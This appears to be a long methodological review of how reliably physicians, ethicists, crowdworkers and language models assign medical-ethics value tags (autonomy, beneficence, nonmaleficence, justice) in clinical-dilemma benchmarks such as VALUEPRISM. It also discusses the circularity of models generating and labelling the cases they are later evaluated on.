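In the narrowest common reading, justice concerns what a health system can afford. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* describes it as determining which resources are available to defined groups of patients. An annotator who reads it this way will write "neutral" for the newborn because the vignette mentions no shortage. VALUEPRISM's definition is broader and covers the distribution of benefits and risks as well as resources. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes may lead to suboptimal medical decisions*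 adds another sense, a practitioner's equal treatment of their own patients.

The broader readings can lead to contradictory tags. One annotator may ask whether the team would take an equally ill baby off the ventilator if nobody expected a disability. If not, comfort care treats this baby unfairly and violates justice. Another may think of the other babies who could use the bed and tag continued ventilation as violating justice.

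*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* distinguishes four senses of justice and notes that two actions can both serve justice yet imply different recommendations. In an invented example, two children are eligible for the one remaining place in a trial of an expensive gene therapy. The sicker child lives far from any specialist centre and may not complete the trial, while the healthier child lives nearby and probably will.

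| Sense of justice | Consideration | What it favours here |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Some patients are sicker or worse off than others | Enrolling the sicker child |
| Equity | Barriers such as location or language keep some patients from care | Enrolling the sicker child |
| Equality | A very expensive therapy takes a disproportionate share of the budget | Enrolling neither child and spending the money more evenly |
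| Overall benefit | A patient who drops out may delay progress for everyone with the disease | Enrolling the healthier child |

Annotators could thus write "promotes justice" for three incompatible decisions. Which sense of "justice" a tag refers to also matters when interpreting a model's choices. All 11 language models in the study chose justice-tagged steps more often than steps tagged with any other value, in 57% to 70% of the cases where justice was at stake. Equality was the most common sense of justice in those choices, but a reader who saw only the justice tag could easily mistake the result for a concern with the worst off.

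Even four senses may be too few, because principles with the same underlying aim can conflict. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) evaluates eight principles for distributing things like organs and vaccines. One of its examples is a choice between saving one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years and saving three 70-year-olds who could each live another 10. Either choice maximizes benefit in some sense, since saving the older patients saves more lives and saving the younger one saves more years of life (60 rather than 30).

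A single choice can even be just on one view and unjust on another. Giving a scarce liver to the sickest patient promotes justice if justice means putting the greatest need first. Persad and colleagues reject this rule when scarcity is persistent because, they argue, it unjustly ignores someone who is healthier now but has a progressive liver disease and may be worse off later. An annotator who agrees with them could choose the tag "violates", while one who judges justice by need would choose "promotes".

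Many people hold several views of justice at once. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan compare principles of need, maximization and equality by applying them to a choice among four patients. When members of the public discussed that choice in small groups, they seemed to favour a combination of all three. An annotator who shares that outlook has to weigh the three principles against one another before writing a single justice tag, and the tag does not record the weight given to each.

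### Which outcome the annotator expects

VALUEPRISM's drafting criteria call for conflicts driven by values rather than by debate over clinical effectiveness, and physicians rejected some candidate cases because the decision depended mainly on clinical evidence. Annotators still need some expectation of what will happen to decide whether an option advances a patient's interests. In the newborn's vignette, she could survive, but the degree of impairment is uncertain. These facts are consistent with both the hopeful and the bleak matrix.

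Two separate judgments go into each beneficence tag, and a toy calculation can separate them. Let p be the chance that continued ventilation leads to a good life for the girl. Give a good outcome a value of 1 and a bad one a value of −k, so that k is how bad the bad outcome is compared with how good the good one is. If annotators write "promotes" whenever the expected value is positive, they do so when

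p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 1, the tag changes at a 50% chance. Two annotators who put the chance at 55% and 45% would therefore choose different tags, although their forecasts differ by only 10 percentage points. Better survival data could lead them to agree. But an annotator with k = 2 needs a chance above 67% to write "promotes". If this annotator and one with k = 1 agreed that the chance was 60%, the first would write "violates" and the second "promotes". They disagree about how bad a life with severe impairment would be for her, and more clinical data on the chances would not resolve that.

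### Which differences more care would remove

Some disagreements are mistakes. A physician may swap the two options or overlook the sentence about the parents' request, and would change the tag after a second look. These mistakes tend to vary from one reading to the next, so having the same physicians tag the same cases again after a few weeks would give a rough idea of how common they are. The mistakes would look rarer than they are if physicians remembered their earlier answers.

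Missing information also causes disagreement. Two annotators may choose different justice tags because they assume different numbers of free intensive care beds, and they would agree if the vignette gave the number. VALUEPRISM's drafting criteria make such gaps likely because they call for removing background details that do not affect the decision, but these details can still affect a tag. Longer vignettes would help, though each added fact might also introduce another value.

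Conceptual differences remain even when all the annotators have read carefully and have the same facts. No further fact about the newborn will settle whether her parents' request counts as an exercise of her autonomy, or whether fairness means helping the sickest or doing the most good. A written rule can make annotators choose the same tags, but it may not change the minds of those who disagreed with it.

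These kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart using only the tags. In the second mock case of *Perception of and attitude toward ethical issues among Korean occupational physicians*, 9 of 70 residents but only 1 of 78 specialists picked nonmaleficence as the main principle. The residents may have expected a worse outcome, or they may have understood the principle differently. The gap could also be due to chance. The overall difference between the two groups' answers in that case had a p-value of 0.025, and eight independent comparisons have about an 18% chance of producing at least one value that low even if the groups never truly differ. The simplest check is to ask annotators for a short reason with each tag, then supply any missing facts and see who changes their answer.

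### Are the principles only headings?

The American philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990) that the principles themselves are the problem. They compared the principles to chapter headings, each covering a variety of considerations that may have little to do with one another. Their main example was justice. They argued that someone who invokes it is saying that we should care about fair distribution, but is not endorsing any account of what is fair. They also objected that beneficence blurs the line between duties and ideals, and that no underlying theory connects the principles or resolves their conflicts. On this view, a physician can use the principles as a reminder of what to think about, but not as a guide to a decision.

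Beauchamp accepts part of the diagnosis. He writes that "little practical content can be drawn directly from the principles", and he defines both beneficence and justice as groups of principles. But he does not consider this a defect, because he sees principles as a starting point. People have to specify them, adding detail until they can guide action in a particular setting. His example is the physician who both treats patients and does research on them. The duty to act in a patient's interest might become a rule that physicians may not enrol their own patients in their research, or that they may do so only after fully disclosing the dual role. When specified principles still conflict, people have to balance them.

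Specification matters most for tagging in this reply. A rule that a parent's decision counts under autonomy when the patient has never had capacity would settle the newborn's autonomy tags. Balancing one principle against another mostly concerns which option to choose and does not settle a tag. Annotators still have to weigh harms within a single principle, though, such as the newborn's death against her pain.

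The two sides never fully converged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beauchamp and Childress have generally tried to incorporate criticisms into their method. Gert kept his approach, common morality, sharply separate from theirs.

Both positions predict poor agreement among annotators who receive only the names of the four principles. Both also suggest that agreement should be worst for beneficence and justice, since each covers several considerations. VALUEPRISM's re-annotation cannot test this, because Chandak and colleagues report a single agreement figure for all four values. Most disagreements involved "neutral", but this does not favour either position. An annotator who reads justice narrowly will write "neutral" where one who reads it broadly writes "violates", whether justice is a mere heading or a real principle that still needs specifying.

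Beauchamp's account predicts that detailed rules will improve agreement within any team that shares them. It does not predict agreement between teams that specify the principles differently, because he holds that bioethics has no canonical content. Clouser and Gert could expect the same results but attribute the improvement to the added rules rather than to the principles. A study could test this by giving two groups identical tagging rules but leaving the names of the principles out of one set. If agreement within each group were equally high, the names would have contributed nothing. Beauchamp could still reply that whoever wrote the rules had relied on the principles.

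High agreement could also come from shared habits. Harris's *In praise of unprincipled ethics* describes the four principles as a useful checklist for newcomers to bioethics but argues that the field would become sterile and uniform if everyone followed them. Physicians who all learned the same checklist might tag a case identically because none of them looks for anything else.

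## Agreement among ethicists, trained coders and crowdworkers

Hospital ethicists label real cases as part of their work, usually with codes for the issues that came up in a consultation. According to *Ethics Services Want to Know How Consult Data Compare to Other Hospitals*, a service with about a dozen consultations a year can spot trends by reading its notes, but one with 120 needs another method. The American ethicist Kelly Armstrong had years of detailed case reports and wanted to turn them into data. *Ethicists Want to Improve Consults but More and Better Data Are Needed* reports that when she asked other hospitals how they tracked consultations, some recorded only the basics and others a great deal. She then developed the Armstrong Clinical Ethics Coding System.

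### Three codes that modify one another

Teti and Armstrong (2025), in *Developing Novel Tools for Bioethics Education*, describe the coding system at Inova Health System in Virginia. The ethicist gives each consultation six codes. The first three record the type of consultation (such as a conflict or a clarification of values), who was involved and how complex it was. The other three name ethical issues, which the ethicist can choose in any combination from nine loose groups. The issues are worded plainly enough for people with no training in ethics.

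The three issue codes are meant to be read together. "Refusal of Recommended Treatment or Testing" paired with "Decisional Capacity" raises questions about how the patient's capacity was assessed and whether it fluctuates. The same code paired with "Religion and Culture" raises questions about whether the patient is fully informed and whether relatives are pressing for a decision the patient doesn't endorse. Teti and Armstrong argue that a colleague learns too little about a case from a single code such as "end-of-life".

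This design makes agreement hard to score. Suppose two coders both pick refusal and family conflict (a code invented for this example) for a case, but one adds capacity and the other adds religion. They share two of the four codes that either of them used, so the Jaccard distance is 0.5. If the third code changes what "refusal" means, they have described two different problems, and 0.5 understates their disagreement. But if the third code is a minor detail, exact matching would overstate it. A reliability study could ask coders to rank their three codes, or have a third person judge whether two sets describe the same problem.

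In *Retrospective analysis of ethics consultations at the Boston Medical Center*, Naito (2015) applied the system to 32 consultations from October 2010 to April 2013 and called the system "validated". Comparing cases requires knowing whether two people who code the same consultations separately would choose the same codes. Without a coefficient from such a test, readers can't tell how much the Boston result depends on who did the coding.

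The result could depend a good deal on who assigned the codes. The most common issues were "Concern About Decision Maker Choices" (14.6%), "Futility / Inappropriate or Nonbeneficial Treatment" (13.5%) and "Clinical Candidacy or Risk / Benefit Analysis" (6.25%). These percentages match 14, 13 and 6 out of 96, which is three codes for each of 32 consultations. If no consultation got the same code twice, futility came up in 13 of 32, or 41%. The last two codes overlap, since a physician who thinks a treatment's risks outweigh its benefits may also call it inappropriate. If a second coder had chosen "risk / benefit" instead of "futility" in four cases, futility would have dropped to 28% and become less common than risk / benefit.

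Naito suggests that futility may come up more often at the Boston hospital than at others, perhaps because of problems specific to it, and considers remedies such as better policies and training in how physicians talk with families. The same difference would appear if the Boston coder used "futility" more readily than coders elsewhere. Even with perfect coding, 13 out of 32 has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

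Coding from written records also hides some disagreement, because the person who writes the note has already decided what the case was about and which facts to include. Two coders may agree closely on that note, even though two ethicists who met the family separately might have written different notes and chosen different codes. A reliability figure from shared notes measures only how consistently coders code the same text. Constructed vignettes have the same limitation, since their writers also select the facts.

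A team can also change how it applies codes over time. Teti and Armstrong report that when the Inova service began, the average request came 52 days after admission and nearly all cases involved conflict. Seven years later, 27% of requests came on the first day. Recording dates takes no judgment, but deciding whether a tense family meeting counts as a conflict or a clarification of values does, and a team that has discussed hundreds of cases may decide differently than it did at the start. Recoding a sample of the early cases, with the dates removed, would show how much the team's coding has changed.

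### Values and topics

None of the Armstrong codes mentioned so far is a value in the sense that the four principles are. Teti and Armstrong avoid relying on the principles because they want a vocabulary that is not specific to ethics and does not reduce cases to the few principles most learners have briefly met. They also cite the bioethicist Autumn Fiester's warning that people can use a few well-known principles as weapons against other valid viewpoints.

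The same is true of the most common categories elsewhere. deSante-Bertkau, McGowan and Antommaria (2018), in *Systematic Review of Typologies Used to Characterize Clinical Ethics Consultations*, examined 30 published studies and found 27 different typologies, with between five and 47 categories each. The most common categories were:

| Category | Typologies that include it, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Do-not-attempt-resuscitation orders | 19 |
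| Capacity | 18 |
| Withholding treatment | 18 |
| Withdrawing treatment | 17 |
| Surrogate or proxy | 16 |

The five categories describe decisions, legal conditions and people, and only seven of the 27 typologies included all five. Two typologies drawn at random have a 49% chance of both including a category for resuscitation orders and a 6% chance of both including all five. Most pairs of hospitals that used these typologies could therefore compare only part of their caseloads, even if each hospital's coders agreed perfectly with each other.

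Raw agreement wouldn't be comparable across typologies either, since two coders who each picked one category at random would agree 20% of the time with five categories and about 2% of the time with 47.

Coders who agree on a case's topic can still disagree about the values at stake. Suppose a family wants a dying patient to stay on a ventilator and the physicians want to stop. Three coders might all write "futility", one because the ventilator prolongs the patient's suffering (nonmaleficence), another because someone else needs the bed (justice), and the third because the physicians may be about to override the family (autonomy). Topics are probably easier to agree on than values, since a resuscitation order, for example, either exists or doesn't. High reliability for consultation codes would therefore be weak evidence that the same coders could agree on value tags.

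Some ethics services don't categorize their consultations. In an interview for *Study Sheds Light on How Clinical Ethics Consults Are Categorized* (2019), Armand Antommaria, one of the review's three authors, said that his own hospital, Cincinnati Children's, had not yet adopted a typology. It handled about 60 consultations a year and summarized the issues in short narratives. The same article quotes Elizabeth Chuang, a researcher at the Montefiore Einstein Center for Bioethics in New York, who wants common categories so that she can check whether clinicians request certain kinds of consultation more often for some ethnic groups. High average agreement would not be enough for that purpose. If coders were quicker to write "conflict" for some families than for others who behaved the same way, the coding itself would create a difference between groups in the data.

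### When respondents write their own answers

In a test of ethical sensitivity, a medical student or clinician reads a vignette and writes down the ethical issues they notice. Coders then score which values the answer mentions, rather than annotating the case itself. The test therefore involves agreement between coders about what a respondent wrote and agreement between respondents about what is at stake in the case.

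Coders can agree perfectly about what students wrote even when the students disagree with each other. Suppose 40 students read a vignette, 10 mention fairness, and both coders identify exactly those 10. The coders' kappa is 1, but two students drawn at random agree on whether to mention fairness only 62% of the time. The kappa shows only that the answers were easy to score, not that the vignette raises an issue of justice.

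Omissions are also hard to interpret. A student who doesn't mention justice may have missed it, thought it irrelevant, considered it too obvious to write down or run out of time. A tag matrix removes some of this ambiguity by requiring an answer for justice, but it also reminds annotators that justice might be at stake, so it can't measure whether they would have noticed on their own. An annotator can be good at judging whether a listed value applies and bad at noticing values unprompted, or the reverse. Agreement is therefore likely to be higher when annotators are given a list of values than when they answer spontaneously, though some of the increase is due to the prompting itself.

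Coders also need a rule for statements that fit several values. "The doctor should have told her" could count as autonomy, because she needs the information to decide, or as nonmaleficence, if the coder is thinking about the harm that followed. Coders can agree more often by always counting disclosure as autonomy, but the respondent may have meant something else.

### Crowdworkers checking ready-made values

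The largest check by crowdworkers concerns everyday situations. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 31,000 situations that people had typed into a public demonstration of a moral-judgment model, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. The language model GPT-4 listed about 218,000 relevant values, rights and duties, and labeled each as supporting the action, opposing it or potentially doing either. This dataset, also called ValuePrism, is separate from the set of clinical dilemmas with the same name.

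Three crowdworkers checked the output for each of 3,000 situations. All three approved 91% of the values, rights and duties and 87% of the labels for support or opposition. Yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.04 for the values, rights and duties, and 0.12 for the labels. Sorensen and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to the skewed data and point to the high raw agreement.

The individual approval rates explain both rates of unanimous approval. Workers approved 97% of the values. If each had approved at that rate regardless of content, all three would have approved 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 91% of them, which is the observed figure. Workers approved 95% of the support labels, and the same calculation gives 86%, compared with 87% observed. The rates of unanimous approval therefore add almost no information beyond the individual rates.

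Such figures could arise because nearly all of GPT-4's values were good, or because the workers approved almost anything that sounded sensible. Showing workers deliberately wrong items could distinguish these explanations, which kappa can't do. Sorensen and colleagues created many such items to train their own model, by pairing situations with values from unrelated situations. If workers rejected most of these pairs, their approval of GPT-4's values would be stronger evidence that those values were good.

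Another of the team's evaluations comes closer to this test because it included more errors. Three workers judged about 700 values with labels from six systems, some much weaker than GPT-4. The table compares this evaluation with the first check and with a task in which two workers compared whole lists of values for the same situation. The first two percentages can be calculated from the unanimous approvals, because when three workers split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees.

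| What crowdworkers judged | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a value from GPT-4 is good | about 94% | 0.04 |
| Whether GPT-4's support label is correct | about 91% | 0.12 |
| Whether a value is relevant, in the six-system test | 90% | 0.07 |
| Whether a support label is correct, in the six-system test | 86% | 0.35 |
| Which of two lists covers more | 67% | 0.39 |
| Which of two lists is better overall | 57% | 0.17 |
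| Which of two lists is more accurate | 46% | 0.05 |

For support labels, raw agreement was lower in the six-system test than in the first check, but kappa was almost three times as high. Workers accepted 93% of GPT-4's labels and 72% of those from the weakest system. The six-system test included more bad labels, and workers agreed to some extent on which ones were bad. This is modest evidence that crowdworkers can judge whether a value supports or opposes an action, and that kappa was low in the first check partly because there were few bad labels to find.

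The comparisons between lists are less encouraging. Workers agreed barely more often than chance on which list was more accurate, and accuracy is what an annotator of clinical cases has to get right. They agreed fairly well on which list covered more, perhaps because they could see which one was longer.

The questions asked also affected how complete the lists appeared. The first group of crowdworkers could add missing values, and did so 0.35% of the time. In a separate survey of about 600 US residents, respondents said 30% of the time that a perspective was missing. Some of the gap arises because many of those answers were just "Yes" or didn't fit the scheme of values, rights and duties, but even a much smaller figure would be many times 0.35%.

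The same survey asked people whether they agreed with each value. Agreement averaged 81% across the 683 items and ranged from 100% down to 8%, for the claim that gratitude might give tenants a duty to tip their landlord. The first crowd check had asked whether someone could reasonably consider the value relevant, and Sorensen and colleagues expected opinions on that to vary less. Clinical annotators likewise need instructions to judge relevance rather than give their own opinion. A physician who thinks a patient's refusal deserves little weight should still tag overriding it as a violation of autonomy, but may not if the instructions seem to ask for a personal opinion.

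People also agree more often when they check a ready-made label than when they choose one. In a hypothetical set of tags, 60% have only one defensible answer and the other 40% could reasonably be "neutral" or "violates". Workers shown a defensible tag would approve it every time. If they chose the tags themselves, picking at random where two were defensible, two workers would agree only 80% of the time. A high approval rate is therefore compatible with a lot of disagreement among people who start from a blank matrix, as the physicians who re-tagged VALUEPRISM did.

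### Three people and 100 everyday dilemmas

In a smaller study, *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had annotators choose labels themselves and separated a question about facts from a question about priorities. They adapted 100 dilemmas from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. In one, a teacher learns that a friend who also teaches is bullying students, and must decide whether to stay silent or report it. Three annotators labelled every dilemma independently.

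For one question, annotators chose which option was better for the person described, whether or not it was right. Here that person is the friend, who obviously benefits if the annotator's choice is to stay silent. Annotators also chose the option they would follow themselves, first from the dilemma alone and again after reading a short account of what each option leads to. Finally, they judged whether the description portrays the person positively, negatively or neutrally.

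| Label | Average pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person | 96% | 0.92 |
| Good, bad or neutral description | 86% | 0.71 |
| Preferred option, before reading the consequences | 66% | 0.32 |
| Preferred option, after reading them | 68% | 0.36 |

The same three people supplied all four labels, so their background can't explain the gap between 0.92 and 0.36. They agreed almost perfectly on whom an option helps but still disagreed about what to do. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person behaves badly and the right choice doesn't favour them, so annotators had to answer the two questions separately.

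Reading the consequences barely changed agreement on the choice, so the disagreement probably came mostly from different priorities. If it had come mostly from different guesses about what would happen, a shared account of the outcome should have reduced it more. However, with only 100 dilemmas and three people, a moderate improvement in agreement could have gone unnoticed.

The figure of 0.92 shows that people can agree on something close to a value tag, but the task was unusually easy. Annotators considered only one specified person's interests and chose between two answers, neither of which was "neutral", the tag involved in most of the disagreements over VALUEPRISM. They also had a written account of what each option would lead to, while a physician tagging the case of the 25-week newborn must guess how the baby will fare. Staying out of trouble is plainly good for a teacher who bullies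 students, but it is harder to judge whether more intensive care is good for a very ill baby, even when the outcome is known.

Shafiei and colleagues also had the annotators mark each option separately as good, neutral or bad for the person. This is closer to VALUEPRISM's three tags for beneficence, but the agreement figures they report are for the two-way question. Publishing agreement on the separate marks would show how much of the 0.92 depends on leaving out "neutral", and would require no new annotators for the dilemmas.

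### Does expertise help?

These groups' agreement rates don't show which group annotates more reliably, because each group did a different task. Crowdworkers agreed on about 94% of their judgments of values, but they were approving values that GPT-4 had already written. The three annotators agreed 96% of the time on who benefits, but they were choosing between only two answers. Physicians agreed on 59% of VALUEPRISM's tags, where they chose among three options for each of four principles in difficult clinical cases.

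The fairest comparisons hold the people or the task constant. The three annotators agreed much more on benefit than on the right decision, and crowdworkers agreed more on bad support labels when there were more of them. Neither result comes from comparing experts with lay people.

Specialists don't always agree about records of ethics consultations either. Bioethics Today's *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation* describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs tool on which raters score the quality of a consultation record on four levels. Inter-rater reliability was poor, at 43%. If that figure is the percentage of matching scores and raters used the levels about equally, 25% of scores would have matched by chance, and agreement corrected for chance would be 0.24. The tool measures quality rather than the values at stake, so this result provides little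 direct evidence about value tags, but it does show that even four levels can be too many for a judgment that depends on several standards. *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation* (Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues, 2018) studied whether training raters would help with such a tool.

Expertise could raise agreement by giving annotators a shared vocabulary. When a physician reveals a diagnosis to a patient's employer, a lay annotator may see that the physician has betrayed the patient but not know which of the four principles covers betrayal. Two ethicists who both learned to put confidentiality under autonomy will choose the same tag. They agree more than two lay people would, although they have noticed nothing in the case that the lay people missed.

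Expertise may also help annotators notice relevant details. An experienced ethicist might ask whether the patient's earlier refusal still applies, or realize that a daughter has no legal authority to decide. Annotators who overlook such details will tag the case differently from those who notice them, even if they understand the principles equally well.

One could separate these effects by first asking the same people plain questions, without showing them any principles. The questions could be whether an option goes against what the patient asked for, leaves the patient worse off, or leaves someone else without a bed. The annotators would then fill in the usual tags. If ethicists and lay people agreed equally well on the plain questions but ethicists agreed more on the tags, the ethicists' advantage would come mostly from knowing the vocabulary. If ethicists also agreed more on the plain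 questions, they might be noticing more, or just sharing assumptions from their training. Planting a few facts with definite consequences, such as an advance refusal halfway through the vignette, would help distinguish these two explanations because annotators' answers could then be checked against a right answer.

Such a study might even find that ethicists agree with each other less than lay annotators do. Lay annotators who think of justice only as sharing out scarce resources will all write "neutral" when a case mentions no shortage. Ethicists know other senses of justice too, and each may apply a different one, so their tags may differ more even though they have considered more of what is at stake.

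## Language models as annotators, and the problem of circularity

Language models can tag cases far faster and more cheaply than physicians, and both VALUEPRISM and *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* relied on them. But the models that helped build these two benchmarks were also evaluated on them. If a model's understanding of autonomy determines which options count as respecting autonomy, any estimate of how much that model values autonomy depends partly on that same understanding.

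### Where models enter the two benchmarks

To make a VALUEPRISM case, Chandak and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a patient case from the medical literature and the two values at its centre. GPT-5.2 wrote a new vignette with the same conflict in different circumstances. An automatic check discarded drafts that were too similar to accepted cases. GPT-5.2 then scored the draft in four roles (clinician, ethics professor, medical editor and decision scientist) and revised it once. In early versions, the team told GPT-5.2 to fix every fault, and it rewrote the cases so heavily that they lost their clinical detail. The team then made the feedback optional.

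GPT-5.2 also assigned the eight tags. A program checked them against the four rules for tag matrices, and a case was excluded if GPT-5.2 failed twice to produce a valid matrix. GPT-5.2 then checked whether the value conflict was clear.

Of the 287 cases that completed the pipeline, physicians had time to review 110, and they rejected 60. Their reasons included that a case seemed contrived, or that the patient's capacity or a surrogate's authority settled it. They edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, changing a median of 42% of the words in the edited vignettes, and revised the tags in 18. Each case has eight tags, so physicians changed between 18 and 144 of the 400 tags. The remaining 64% to 95.5% are as GPT-5.2 wrote them.

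*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* chose the value labels before generating the cases. The team picked a rare disease and two values, then had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, write a case in which each option supports one value and harms the other. A simulated clinician and a simulated bioethicist criticized the draft for up to five rounds, and another model scored the result out of 10. For cases that scored at least 7, an automated value-tagging method adapted from VALUEPRISM rated how far each option promotes or opposes each of the four values. The team kept most of the cases in which these ratings matched the intended pair.

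| Step | VALUEPRISM | *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the cases | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 |
| Criticizing the drafts | GPT-5.2 in four roles | Simulated clinician and bioethicist |
| Choosing the value labels | GPT-5.2, after writing the case | The team, before GPT-4.1 wrote the case |
| Checking the labels automatically | Four rules, then GPT-5.2 | Match with an automated value assignment |
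| Human review | Two physicians per case, who could reject it | Six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds |
| Models tested | 12, including GPT-5.2 | 11, including GPT-4.1 |

The six human reviewers in the rare-disease study carried out what the study calls a feasibility audit, and some cases had two reviewers. They could edit or remove a case if it was clinically implausible, had too little to do with rare-disease care, was medically one-sided or lacked two defensible options. None of these criteria covers whether the value labels are right. The study's discussion claims that human review found the labels correct, but it gives no count or agreement figure, and the appendix includes the prompts for the simulated reviewers but no instructions for the human ones. Readers therefore can't tell how often a person would have chosen the same labels.

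In VALUEPRISM, GPT-4o-mini also read each free-text response and recorded which option the response recommended. A human reviewer who could not see the model's output reached the same answer for all 50 responses in a random sample, so the true error rate is probably below 6%. This use of a model is fairly harmless, because it is usually much clearer which option a response recommends than what "promotes justice" means.

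### When a model's notion of a value sets the scale

In one of the rare-disease cases, a 35-year-old woman has a progressive genetic disorder that stiffens her legs and makes her fall. She asks for an experimental gene therapy with a small but meaningful chance of improving her mobility, although nearly as many patients have suffered serious, irreversible harm as have improved. Supportive care would not slow the disease. The labels are autonomy for giving the therapy and nonmaleficence for refusing it. An annotator starting from a blank matrix might well say that the therapy also promotes beneficence, since it is the only option that could improve her condition. If a model chooses the therapy for that reason, the choice still counts toward autonomy.

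The cases can also contain assumptions about what a value involves. When GPT-4.1 wrote cases with a justice option, it nearly always put a committee in charge. Among those with a recorded decision-maker, 108 had a committee, nine had a medical team and two had an individual. (The study reports figures three times as large because it counts responses from three models.) The study defends this imbalance as realistic because institutions usually make allocation decisions.

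The imbalance still affects one of the study's main findings, a strong association between who decides and which value a model selects (Cramér's V = 0.504, on a scale from 0 to 1). Some association would appear even if the models chose at random, because they can select justice only in cases that offer it, and committees decide nearly all of those. The tested models' apparent deference to committees may therefore come partly from how GPT-4.1 wrote the cases.

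In VALUEPRISM, Chandak and colleagues compared the value profiles of 12 models (their inferred weights on the four values) with the pooled profile of 25 physicians. GPT-5.2 was the furthest from the physicians, even though it had helped to create the scale. On a distance measure that runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1, it scored 0.176, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.016. GPT-5.2 gave autonomy a weight of 6%, compared with the physicians' 44%.

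Self-tagging therefore does not necessarily make a model look better than it is. Tags record how each option affects a value, and a model can tag an option accurately and still choose it. In the psychiatric case, a model could record that the hold violates autonomy and promotes beneficence, then choose the hold every time. Comparing its tags with its choices would show how little weight it gives to autonomy.

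Self-tagging may also make a model look more single-minded, because the same notion of beneficence guides both its tags and its choices. GPT-5.2 put the most weight on beneficence of the 12 models, at 68%, but Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max, which had no part in building the benchmark, put 67% on it. GPT-5.2 was also not unusually consistent on its own cases. It gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 80% of them, compared with 82% for the median model. In the rare-disease study, GPT-4.1 chose justice about 69% of the time when it was at stake, as did GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 4.

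Given these comparisons, the model that wrote the cases is unlikely to have had a large advantage or disadvantage. The comparisons can't show whether the scale distorts every model's results in the same way, because the same tags applied to every model. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the profiles using physicians' blind tags, GPT-5.2 was still among the three models furthest from the physicians, but this check kept the original tag wherever the physicians had no majority.

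### Cases that models filter out

A benchmark built this way contains only cases whose model-assigned tags passed the rules. As shown earlier, one debatable tag can decide whether a matrix passes. If GPT-5.2 picks the failing tag on both attempts, the case is dropped before any physician sees it, even though physicians might have picked the other tag and seen a real dilemma.

In the rare-disease study, such filtering removed every case that set justice against nonmaleficence. Each one failed the quality checks, the value matching or the human review, which the study attributes to inappropriate tags, clinical infeasibility or the lack of a true dilemma. But such conflicts can be written, since VALUEPRISM has 12 cases in which the two values are in tension. The finding that models favour justice therefore rests on cases that set it against autonomy or beneficence. A model that usually puts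 justice ahead of a patient's wishes might not put it ahead of avoiding harm.

In VALUEPRISM, physicians who blindly tagged the cases that survived filtering agreed only 59% of the time, so the automatic checks evidently let through many tags that physicians find debatable. The checks may also have removed cases that physicians would have found clear, but confirming this would require the discarded drafts. Filtering would be less worrying if it left only cases that everyone finds clear, because their tags would be reliable even though the cases would be unrepresentative.

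### When models make the same mistakes

In the rare-disease study, a match between the intended values and the automated assignment counts as a sign that the label is right. The match is weaker evidence if the intended values and the automated assignment are prone to the same mistakes.

Suppose that 20 of 100 cases are labelled with the wrong value pair and that an automated checker also errs on 20 cases. For simplicity, assume that each case has only one possible wrong label. If the errors are independent, the checker will agree with four of the wrong labels and 64 of the right ones. Keeping only the matches leaves 68 cases, of which 6% have the wrong label. But if the checker errs on 17 of the same 20 cases, 94 cases remain and 18% of them are wrong. Filtering has then lowered the error rate only from 20% to 18%, even though the match rate is 94% rather than 68%.

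Recent work suggests that the second situation is closer to the truth for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined data that included results from HELM, a public collection of language model tests. In those results, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so using better models does not by itself make their labels more independent.

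Voting among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

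Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors of k annotators all have the same variance and a correlation of r with one another, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

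k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent annotators. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The comparison between models and people is rough because the human range comes from other studies, and any sensible forecaster will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

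Unlike legal questions and forecasts, many value tags may have no right answer, so models could share an interpretation of justice without sharing an error. VALUEPRISM offers some evidence that models judge clinical ethics cases alike, though it compares their choices rather than their tags. Pairs of models picked the same option in 60% to 92% of the cases, and pairs of physicians did so in 38% to 82%. A tag is therefore probably better supported when two physicians independently choose it than when two models do.

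### When reviewers can see the tags

The first physician to review each VALUEPRISM case saw GPT-5.2's tags along with the vignette. People who see a plausible answer may accept it even when they would have written something else on their own. If that happened, the physician's approval is weaker evidence for the tags than it seems.

Reviewers revised the tags in 18 of the 50 cases they kept, so they did not accept everything GPT-5.2 produced. But even this figure may overstate how often they disagreed with the model, because they also rewrote many of the vignettes, and new facts can require new tags.

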